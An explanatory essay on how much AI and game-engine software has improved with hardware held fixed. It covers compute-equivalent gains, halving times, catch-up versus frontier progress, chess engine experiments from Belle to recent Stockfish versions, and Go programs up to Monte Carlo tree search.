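# Historical evidence of AI and software progress with hardware held fixed

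## What it means to hold hardware fixed

Computer programs that play games, solve equations or answer questions get better through improvements in hardware and software. Chips get faster and cheaper, and developers buy more of them. Algorithms, code, training methods and data also improve. Hardware and software usually improve together. For example, a company typically uses more chips and better methods to build a stronger AI model than it used for the previous one, so the release alone does not show how much each contributed.

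Software progress is improvement that does not depend on more or better hardware. Researchers have measured it in chess and Go programs, mathematical solvers, image classifiers and language models. If chip shortages, limits on electricity or regulation stopped computing power from growing, all further progress would have to come from software, and these measurements are the main evidence on how fast it could be. However, "the same hardware" can mean the same laptop, the same number of arithmetic operations or the same budget in dollars, and a gain measured one way may disappear when measured another.

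### Three budgets

*Compute* means an amount of computation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Compute for AI falls into three categories. Running compute is used by the finished program to play a move, solve a problem or answer a query. Training compute is used to train one model. Research compute is all the compute developers use to find and test improvements, including experiments and failed runs.

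Anyone can install the newest version of Stockfish, a free chess program (or "engine"), on an old laptop and play it against a much earlier version on the same machine, with the same thinking time for both. That match holds fixed only the compute used to run the engines. Since 2020, Stockfish has used a neural network called NNUE to judge positions. It runs efficiently on ordinary processors, but the developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. By version 18, they could train Stockfish's networks on more than 100 billion positions' worth of evaluation data from another engine, Lc0. The training and the evaluations are done on other machines, so the match doesn't hold their compute fixed.

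Testing the code takes even more computation. Stockfish's developers check proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on a shared framework called Fishtest. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, these tests had used more than 20,200 years of processor time by June 2026 to play over 10 billion games, or roughly a minute per game.

Most historical comparisons fix running compute or training compute and let the rest grow. A *compute cap*, a limit that keeps the total supply of computation constant, would fix running, training and research compute. This difference matters because developers often need large experiments to learn whether an idea works. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *On the Origin of Algorithmic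 Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that limits on compute would make improvements harder to discover and to exploit. So a rate of software progress measured while research compute was growing may well overstate the rate under a cap.

Even within a single budget, measured progress can depend on the unit used. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Flash Attention, a faster way of carrying out one of the main computations in a language model. It saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so it counts as an improvement when measured in time but not when measured in FLOP.

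Training costs in dollars reflect hardware progress as well as software progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200 times. It also reports that the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months. Over four years, hardware progress at these rates gives a factor of 4 and software progress a factor of about 40. Together they give a factor of 160, reasonably close to the observed fall.

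### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure of software improvement is the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs for the same performance. If an old training recipe needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 10^20 / (2.5 × 10^19) = 4.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term "post-training enhancements" for improvements that developers add after a model's main training. They measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without the enhancement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced one. The gain is C′/C.

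"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. The paper relies on other researchers' published results, so many of its estimates are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used over 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times its training compute, which shows only that the gain is above 7. These gains are specific to each task, so a model with a gain of 20 on arithmetic is not generally as good as one trained with 20 times the compute.

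A method can also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given performance while increasing the compute needed to run the system. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a model generates 100 candidate solutions to a math problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the best. This improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 26, and preparing the verifier takes only about 0.05% of the compute used for the original training. But running the system takes 200 times as much compute. The method counts as a large software improvement if only training compute is measured, but someone with a fixed machine for answering queries might not be able to use it.

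The result also depends on the chosen performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes software look unimportant, but might need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a hard one, which makes software appear to explain almost everything. In an image recognition example from the blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the choice of target changed the estimated halving time by a factor of ten.

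The same post distinguishes two ways to measure the gain from 2020 to 2024. One is how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the 2024 result, and the other is how much less the 2024 methods would need to match the 2020 result. People often treat these as the same number. They are the same if the gain is constant across scales, but some gains change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that gives a 2× gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10^25 FLOP.

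### From yearly rates to halving times

Some researchers report software progress as a yearly factor and others as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute requirement to fall by half. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t months it is g^(−t/12) of what it was. Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives

halving time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 3× a year, this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months.

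| Yearly factor | Halving time | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 1/8 of the original |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1/27 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1/1,000 |
| 16× | 3.0 months | 1/4,096 |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1/216,000 |

The last two rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They are two interpretations of the same data on recent language models. (The study converts 16× to 2.9 months rather than 3 because of rounding.) Its forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% confidence interval from 2× to 200×, which corresponds to halving times from 12 months down to about 1.6. A hundredfold range in the yearly factor therefore becomes only about an eightfold range in the halving time, so it is worth converting back to yearly factors before deciding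 that two estimates roughly agree.

Halving times that nearly agree can still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published halving times for language models: 8 months, 6 months and 7½ months. The first two are for training compute and the third is for running compute, so they don't independently confirm one rate. The author attributes the third mostly to *distillation*, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

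### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Suppose one model reaches a certain score in 2023 with 10^25 FLOP of training, and a different model reaches it in 2025 with 10^23. This hundredfold fall in the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance is *catch-up progress*. *Frontier progress at fixed compute* is the rise between 2023 and 2025 in the best performance achievable with 10^25 FLOP. Under a compute cap, the rate of frontier progress is the main concern, but most direct measurements are of catch-up progress.

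Pilz and colleagues draw the relationship as a curve, with spending on training compute along the bottom and performance up the side. Better methods shift the curve to the left, which they call the access effect, since more people can afford a given performance. The same shift raises the curve above any given amount of spending, which they call the performance effect. (Their horizontal axis is money, so cheaper chips move the curve as well. With FLOP on the axis, only software does.)

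The same reduction in the compute needed for a given result can raise performance at fixed compute by a lot or a little, depending on how steeply performance rises with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on a test, a tenfold efficiency gain also adds 10 points at fixed compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 point, the same efficiency gain adds 1 point. Once scores reach a ceiling, it adds nothing. Pilz and colleagues note that programs for reading handwritten digits have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Developers could spend decades reducing the compute such programs need, with hardly any visible gain in the best accuracy.

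Distillation makes a model's own training compute an even less complete measure of the compute needed to produce it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the original. The usual accounting counts only the smaller model's training, which gives an efficiency gain of more than 30 times. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute. The saving therefore helps only those who already have BERT, not someone trying to build the first model of that quality. More generally, Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model beyond 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not unlock higher ones at 10^25.

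*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also suggests that catch-up progress may be faster than frontier progress because a first success shows competitors that something is possible, and because the methods themselves may leak. On the other side, it says that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms are especially valuable there, because the alternative is an enormous increase in compute. So the gap between the two rates may vary, and a catch-up rate of 10× a year does not establish how fast the frontier would move under a cap.

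Measuring the frontier directly is harder because it requires estimating how well the old methods would have done with much more compute than anyone gave them at the time. Researchers usually train models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolate.

### Reading Elo ratings

Chess and Go programs have no exam score, only results against opponents. Rating lists convert those results into *Elo* points, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

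1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), has the same values for leads of 99–106 and 198–206 points. The federation uses the table for its own ratings, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* offers the formula as a close approximation to it.

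Only differences in Elo are meaningful, and only among players rated in the same pool. A program rated 3,500 on one list is not necessarily stronger than a program rated 3,400 on another. Very large differences are also hard to measure head to head. Increasing a lead from 100 to 200 Elo adds about 12 percentage points to the expected score, while increasing it from 700 to 800 adds less than one, so a few lucky draws can shift the estimate a lot. Testers avoid this problem by including opponents of intermediate strength.

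Researchers can convert an Elo gain into a compute-equivalent gain if they have measured how much the old program improves with extra running compute. Suppose each doubling of its thinking time adds 50 points (an invented figure). A new program that is 200 points stronger at equal time then matches the old program given four doublings, or 16 times as much time, so the compute-equivalent gain is 16-fold. However, the number of points a doubling adds may change as the program gets more time.

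### Old and new programs on old and new machines

The cleanest way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run both old and new programs on both old and new machines. Researchers have done this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a logical formula. The figures below are invented examples of how many seconds each combination might take to solve the same set of problems.

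| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 | 50 |
| New program | 100 | 4 |

The baseline is the old program running on the old machine. Running the old program on the new machine isolates the effect of hardware, here a speedup of 20. Running the new program on the old machine holds hardware fixed and isolates the effect of software, a speedup of 10. Running the new program on the new machine gives the whole historical change, a speedup of 250.

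If the two kinds of progress were independent, the last figure would be 20 × 10 = 200. The extra factor of 1.25 means the new program suits the new machine better, perhaps because it uses the larger memory. Software progress has two equally correct values, 10 on the old machine and 12.5 on the new one, and a comparison on only one machine would not show the difference.

The test of the new program on the old machine is also the one most often missing. The old computer may no longer work, or it may have too little memory for the new program. Even when every combination of program and machine has been tested, the comparison holds fixed only the compute used to run the programs. A modern program may be fast on the old machine because its developers found good settings by running experiments on thousands of newer machines.

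## Chess engines run on the same machine

Chess has one of the longest records of software progress on fixed hardware. Matches between old and new engines show fairly clearly how many Elo points better software has added. Converting those points into a compute-equivalent gain is much harder, because doubling the compute an engine runs on can add 300 points to a weak engine and almost nothing to a very strong one.

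### How an engine turns computation into strength

An engine looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, stops at some depth, and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A single move by one side is a *ply*. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the size of the tree by about that number. With 35 moves per position, a plain search of 8 plies visits 35^8 positions, or about 2 trillion.

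*Alpha-beta pruning* removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found a move that secures a score of 3. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply holds the score to 2. The second move can't be better than the first, so the engine skips all the other replies to it. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that if the engine tries the best moves first, the work for m moves per position and depth d falls from m^d to about m^(d/2). Each ply then multiplies the work by √35, or about 6, and the 8-ply search needs only about 1.5 million positions. To get a good move order, engines search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and use each round to order the moves for the next. They also store the scores of positions they have already searched, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position.

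Selective search saves more work but doesn't guarantee the same answer. With *late move reductions*, the engine searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. With *null-move pruning*, it lets one side move twice in a row and abandons the line if the other side is still winning comfortably. This fails in the rare positions where having to move is a disadvantage. Regan credits these two techniques with much of the gain from software, and says that with late move reductions, searching one ply deeper can take less than twice the work. He also cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware 50 times as fast.

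Better pruning also makes faster hardware more useful. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions searched by 6, doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply. If each ply multiplies it by 1.5, the same doubling adds 1.7 plies. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the engine's developers, lists how many positions each version searches to reach a given depth from the starting position. For depth 49, the counts imply an average factor per ply of 1.68 for Stockfish 10 and 1.49 for Stockfish 17, so the older version searches 338 times as many positions. This ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the newer version skips more moves on the way to "depth 49" and may miss things the older one would find. Only games can show whether searching deeper makes up for what the extra pruning misses.

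Evaluation, the scoring of positions at the end of a search, improved separately. For decades programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand. A knight or bishop was worth a bit more than three pawns and a rook about five, with adjustments for weak pawns, mobility and king safety. Programmers first chose these weights by judgment and later tuned them automatically using very large numbers of test games.

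Stockfish 12 was the first version with the NNUE network. A network takes longer to compute than a few rules, and a slower evaluation means a shallower search. NNUE limits this slowdown by keeping running totals in its first layer and updating them only for the pieces that a move affects. The developers measured the effect of these updates with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Without the incremental updates, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

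*SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish's documentation, which rates the handwritten evaluation about 250 points below the network. In a tournament between versions 7 and 15 at 5 seconds per game plus 0.05 seconds per move, the step from version 11 to 12 added 174 to 217 points, depending on the set of openings. No other step added more than 97. The network also made endgame tables nearly useless. These tables, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces, added about 16 points to version 11 and under 3 to version 15.

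The developers compile the engine to use vector instructions such as AVX2, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. Processors from the 1990s don't have them, so a 1997 computer would probably not get the full benefit of the network, even with enough memory to run it.

### What the rating lists hold constant

Several volunteer groups publish engine ratings. The oldest series comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays engines against one another on standard hardware at tournament time limits. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the best SSDF program rose close to linearly from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives a rate of about 50 Elo a year over four decades.

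The 50 points a year include gains from hardware as well as software, because SSDF's standard hardware changed over time. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a machine with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. At about the same time, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other lists show a large jump around then with no hardware change, so Grace concludes that SSDF introduced a much better engine and a much better computer together.

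She also tries to break down the 120 points. Comparisons of versions of the engine Rybka on another list suggest 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 for the move to a 64-bit operating system. Two doublings and the new operating system therefore account for 90 to 150 points, which leaves 0 to 30 for doubling the processor speed. That is less than the 60 points chess programmers usually assumed.

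The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) adjust for differences between testers' computers by giving engines less thinking time on faster machines. The blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May uses an Intel i7-4770K as its reference, with two minutes per game plus one second per move, and covers 1.96 million games between 2,782 programs. Comparisons within such a list hold running compute roughly fixed if the engines use the same number of processors. However, testers sometimes change how they calculate ratings. On a third list, CEGT, the top engines' ratings all fell by about 200 points in 2012. Grace attributes this to a change of method, since the older and supposedly stronger programs were still available.

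Comparing engines within one list at one date avoids this problem. Grace found that Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated about 200 points below Rybka 4.1 on CCRL with equivalent hardware. The highest-rated engine on the same number of processors was 256 points above Rybka 1.1. These gains came from software, but mostly in one jump, so they are weak evidence of the usual yearly rate.

For the longer record, Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the 50 points a year, but calls the evidence very noisy. David Levy and Monty Newborn had earlier attributed 200 points to each extra ply that faster hardware made possible between 1978 and 1989. Their estimate accounts for all of the best programs' improvement in those years. As Grace points out, this would mean software contributed almost nothing for a decade, which is hard to believe.

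### Stockfish 8 on the processors of the 1990s

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke estimated how a modern engine would have performed on old computers instead of looking for the machines themselves. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that still had handwritten evaluation.

Hippke first established a rating for Stockfish 8 at a known speed. He then had the engine play copies of itself with half as much time, starting with 90 seconds against 45, then 45 against 22.5, and so on. Each match showed how many rating points the engine lost from one halving, and adding up the losses gave a rating for every amount of computation. He began with 100 games per match and later used 1,000. Finally, he used published benchmarks to find which processors could search the corresponding number of positions per move in a normal tournament game, considering only those that had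 cost less than $1,000.

| Processor | Year | Positions per second with Stockfish 8 | Halvings below the 2021 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485,000 | 0 |
| Pentium III 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 9.1 |
| Pentium 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 13.5 |
| 386DX 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 16.1 |

In a 2020 experiment, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home processor from 1997. On a 100 MHz 486, a processor available in 1994, it fell to the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Repeating the experiment in 2021 gave different numbers but the same general pattern.

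IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. If the estimate is right, an ordinary home computer could have done the same with software that nobody had yet written. Hippke's chart shows Deep Blue at 2,900, a figure he chose by hand because Kasparov was rated about 2,860 and Deep Blue won narrowly. Regan's analysis of the moves in the match puts Deep Blue's play at 2,850, plus or minus 190 points, so 2,900 is plausible but uncertain. The comparison with Stockfish is even less certain, because engines and humans have played too few games against each other to align their ratings precisely.

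The test slowed the engine down but didn't otherwise recreate a 1997 computer. Memory is probably a small part of the difference. At one minute per game, Stockfish's developers found no clear loss of strength when they cut the memory for stored positions from 64 MB to 16 MB, but a 48-point loss at 1 MB. The larger difference is that programmers developed Stockfish 8 on much faster machines.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

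Chess programmers long used the rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points. In the 1970s Ken Thompson tested the idea with his chess machine Belle by playing copies that searched to different depths against one another. Each extra ply added about 200 points up to a rating of about 2,000, and less above that. If each extra ply takes six times as much computation, 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling.

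By 1990 experts were drawing opposite conclusions from experiments like this. Hans Berliner and colleagues expected that deeper search would not produce world-championship play in the foreseeable future without more chess knowledge. The team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected a rating of 3,400 for a search 14 or 15 plies deep. Regan places the actual result between the two forecasts.

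A later series for the engine Houdini 3, which Hippke added to his own results, shows the diminishing returns over a much wider range. Each row gives the rating difference between the engine and a copy of itself that searches half as many positions per move. Hippke guessed the top rating of 3,200 because the original experiment did not include one, and the other ratings come from subtracting the differences from it.

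| Positions per move, before and after doubling | Elo gained | Rating after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 1,583 |
| 4,000 → 8,000 | 280 | 1,863 |
| 8,000 → 16,000 | 237 | 2,100 |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 208 | 2,308 |
| 32,000 → 64,000 | 179 | 2,487 |
| 64,000 → 128,000 | 156 | 2,643 |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 2,779 |
| 256,000 → 512,000 | 134 | 2,913 |
| 512,000 → 1,024,000 | 115 | 3,028 |
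| 1,024,000 → 2,048,000 | 93 | 3,121 |
| 2,048,000 → 4,096,000 | 79 | 3,200 |

Suppose a programmer improves an engine by 287 points at equal computation. If the improvement takes it from 2,913 to 3,200, the old version needs the last three doublings in the table to catch up, because 115 + 93 + 79 = 287. The compute-equivalent gain is 2^3 = 8. At the bottom of the table, one doubling adds 303 points, so the same improvement is equivalent to slightly less than one doubling, or about 1.9 times the compute. Above 3,200, if every further doubling adds at most 79 points, the old version would need at least 287/79 = 3.6 doublings, or 12 times the compute.

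So a gain like "software added 300 points" can't be converted into a single amount of compute. The curve also differs between engines. In Hippke's test, Stockfish 8's gain fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million positions per move, while Houdini's was still above 70 at 4 million.

At the top of the range, measurements differ even for the same engine. Hippke found a gain of only 14 points when going from 45 to 90 seconds, in a match of 100 games. A participant in the forum thread *Stockfish 8* puts the gain from a doubling at about 90 points for games of two and a half to five minutes. If 85% of games are draws, a 100-game match has a margin of error of about 26 points either way. That is too small to explain the difference, so the test conditions must matter too. In an older test by Stockfish's developers, an engine with eight minutes per game beat a copy with one minute by 218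 points, or 73 per doubling.

### How much progress is adaptation to bigger computers

AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2021 whether comparisons like these exaggerate software progress. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* divides the historical improvement into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third part could cause exaggeration because programmers design engines for the computers of their day. An algorithm that is useless on a slow computer may work very well on a fast one, and in a test on the fast computer, the whole gain would look like software progress.

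Christiano proposed two matches to separate the parts, and offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

In the first match, the old engine runs on the hardware it was written for, and the tester reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. This measures improvement on the problem the old programmers were trying to solve. It may understate what software could have achieved on the old hardware, since hardly anyone still writes engines for slow machines. In the second match, the new engine runs on its own modern hardware, and the tester increases the old engine's compute until it catches up. The measured gain combines general improvement with adaptation to bigger computers.

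Christiano imagined a pair of programs in which the new engine needed only 1% of the old hardware in the first match, while the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. He also wanted testers to match the old machine's memory and to exclude opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that would have required too much computing power in the old engine's day.

Hippke ran a version of the first match with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, and Stockfish 8. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because later versions contain a network trained with large amounts of modern compute. From the resulting graphs, Christiano concluded that the newer software would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware progress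 was much larger than software progress at the 1995 level of play.

The comparison reverses at the 2015 level of play. Christiano found that the old algorithms basically could not scale up that far, so they would have fallen short on almost any amount of hardware. He considered the 50-fold figure more useful for the case of a project that suddenly gained twenty years of software progress while everyone else still had 1995 software.

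In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke also tried the second match, running Rebel 6, whose predecessor had won a world championship in 1992, on a modern machine against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Published ratings, with Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium, put the two engines 1,129 points apart, but the result couldn't show how much of that gap the modern hardware had closed.

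He then compared two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021). The older version needed about 32 times as much thinking time to match the newer one (uncertainty range 30 to 35). A good home processor became about 8 times faster over the same period, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

The result is less clear in Elo. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much compute added 189 points. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 were 631 points apart in the developers' own tests of one version against another, so hardware accounted for 30% of the gap. On CCRL, where they also played many other engines, the gap was only 379 points, and hardware accounted for 50%. Hippke therefore attributes 50 to 70% of the progress to software. All his games lasted 30 seconds or less. Stockfish 13 also includes the neural network, so part of the software's 32-fold advantage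 came from computation done in training.

### Recent versions of Stockfish

Stockfish's developers now publish a more direct measurement of this kind. They give an old version more time until it scores 50% against a new one. At 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17. At 60 seconds plus 0.6, they estimate 16 times. (The match results they list for the longer games stop at 8 times, where Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind, so the 16 seems to be an extrapolation.)

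Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 at equal time was almost the same in short and long games, at 165 and 164 Elo points, but the compute Stockfish 14 needed to match it rose from 6 times as much to 16 times. If Stockfish 17 were six times as efficient at every amount of compute, the factor would have stayed at 6 and the Elo gap would have shrunk in longer games, where each doubling of compute is worth less. The newer version is therefore a *scale-dependent improvement*, one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Earlier versions show a weaker form of the pattern. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports gains of 96, 58 and 71 points for versions 8, 9 and 10 in the short games and 100, 69 and 66 in the long ones.

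| Comparison at fixed hardware | Years apart | Compute-equivalent gain | Average yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz to Stockfish 8, at Fritz's level | 21 | about 50× | 1.2× |
| Stockfish 3 to 13, at version 13's level | 8 | about 32× | 1.5× |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 10-second games | 3.2 | about 6× | 1.8× |
| Stockfish 14 to 17, 60-second games | 3.2 | about 16× | 2.4× |

The yearly factors rise down the table, but this is weak evidence that software progress sped up. The first row measures how little compute the new engine needs to match the old one, while the other rows measure how much the old engine needs to match the new one. The later comparisons also take place at much higher levels of play, where gaining a given number of Elo points takes more doublings of compute.

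Stockfish has gained Elo steadily across its recent major versions. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over its predecessor, Stockfish 17 and 18 each gained up to 46, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44. These figures are the best results in the developers' tests, not averages. In late 2025, in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025), the engine tester Stefan Pohl attributed a recent improvement to a new kind of network input that represents threats between pieces and to a memory trick that speeds up many copies of the engine running on the same machine. He expected progress to stall again after that, but Stockfish 19 made its gain with another new set of network inputs and changes to the training method.

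### Draws and the limits of the scale

Chess is almost certainly a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. As engines approach perfect play, they lose less often, so improvements show up less in the score. In one test, two copies of Stockfish 8 played 3,000 games against each other and drew 85% of them.

Regan uses this to argue that ratings have a ceiling. Suppose an engine with rating R could draw a share d of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. Its expected score would be d/2. Under the Elo formula the perfect player's lead would be

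400 log₁₀(2/d − 1).

If the engine could draw half its games against the perfect player, the perfect player would be 191 points ahead. If it could draw 90%, the lead would be only 35. Better software or hardware could not gain more than this lead against this engine.

Kai Laskos made a similar prediction from measurements. The Chessprogramming wiki describes an experiment by Andreas Strangmüller in which the engine Komodo 9.3 played against a copy of itself that had twice the time, with 3,000 games for each doubling. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (2016), Laskos extrapolated from the results that doubling the time would stop helping at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL's scale, where every game between the copies would be drawn. He called it a guess. CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 on eight processors, within the range Laskos gave for Komodo's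 limit, and later versions of Stockfish still beat earlier ones.

They can do so partly because the developers changed the test. Many of their games now start from openings that give one side a clear advantage, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with colors reversed. The stronger engine tends to win with the better side and draw with the worse one. In one-minute games from such openings, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo. From balanced openings on the same hardware, its lead is only 72 Elo.

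To reduce this dependence, the developers also count pairs of games and leave out those in which the engines finish level. Their formula is

100 log₁₀[(2W₂ + W₁) / (2L₂ + L₁)],

where W₂ is the number of pairs in which the newer engine wins both games and W₁ the number in which it wins one and draws the other. L₂ and L₁ are the corresponding counts for its losses. On this scale the lead is 221 points with the unbalanced openings and 205 with the balanced ones, so the two tests nearly agree.

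From balanced openings, however, the practical difference between the two versions is small. When Stockfish 14 gets eight times as much time as Stockfish 17 in the longer games, 92% of the pairs are tied and Stockfish 17 leads by only 7 Elo points. At equal time it leads by 72 points, an expected score of about 60%. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore come with only a modest improvement in ordinary results once play is close to perfect.

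## Go programs before and after neural networks

Chess engines gained strength fairly steadily for decades by refining the same kind of search. That search worked badly in Go, and Go programmers replaced their methods twice, in 2006 and 2015. The second replacement made programs far stronger while playing on less hardware, but training them took a great deal of computation.

### Why chess search failed in Go

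In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 board. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by occupying or surrounding more of the board. Players measure differences in strength by the number of handicap stones, or free moves at the start, that the weaker player needs for an even game. Amateur ranks, called kyu for weaker players and dan for stronger ones, are about one stone apart.

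*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind. The paper gives typical figures of 250 legal moves per position in Go and 35 in chess. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess. A search of 1.5 million positions therefore reaches 8 plies in chess but only about 5 in Go.

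A shallow search can still work if the program judges positions well. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, and the players may not settle that until much later. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the AI researcher Eric Jang describes a group of white stones that any human player would consider lost. A computer following the literal scoring rules gives White points for the group until Black captures it. Nobody managed to write evaluation rules that were both fast and accurate enough for alpha-beta search.

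### Hand-written knowledge

Early Go programs relied on hand-written patterns and rules, along with narrow searches of local fights. Grace follows their progress through the Ing Cup, a computer competition that ran until 2000. Each year's winner played young human players of about 6 dan, with prizes for beating them at smaller and smaller handicaps.

The programs improved by a bit less than one stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and stayed the same for three years during another period. Part of the unevenness came from the contest, which recorded progress only in steps of two stones. The rate includes the effect of faster computers, which can't be separated out because data on the hardware are not readily available.

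### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), introduced in 2006, doesn't need a rule for judging unfinished positions. The program follows a path through moves it has already examined, adds a new position at the end, and plays a fast, partly random game from there to the finish, called a *rollout*. It then uses the result to update the average for every move on the path. After thousands of rollouts, it plays the move it has tried most often. The program searches deepest along the moves that do well, so the large number of legal moves matters less.

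To choose which move to follow, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is a prior estimate of how likely a strong player is to choose it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried move A 80 times and move B 19 times. If A has Q = 0.10 and P = 0.5, its score is 0.16. If B has Q = 0.08 and P = 0.4, its score is 0.28, so the program tries B next even though its average is lower.

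Go programs reached strong amateur level with Monte Carlo tree search. Grace reports that making a program six times faster added about 260 Elo points in the middle of the strength range, or about 100 per doubling, and less at higher levels. In a 2008 experiment, MoGo, one of the best programs of the time, needed 64 simulations per move to match the weaker FatMan at 1,024. If a simulation took the same compute in both programs, MoGo's compute-equivalent gain was 16. The two programs are from the same period, so this doesn't give a rate of progress.

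Between 2009 and 2013, a version of the program Zen gained nearly one dan a year on a public Go server. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades and that hardware accounted for about half of the improvement. Progress shows no clear sign of lasting acceleration after 2006, but the records from before programs played on public servers are so poor that a jump could have gone unnoticed.

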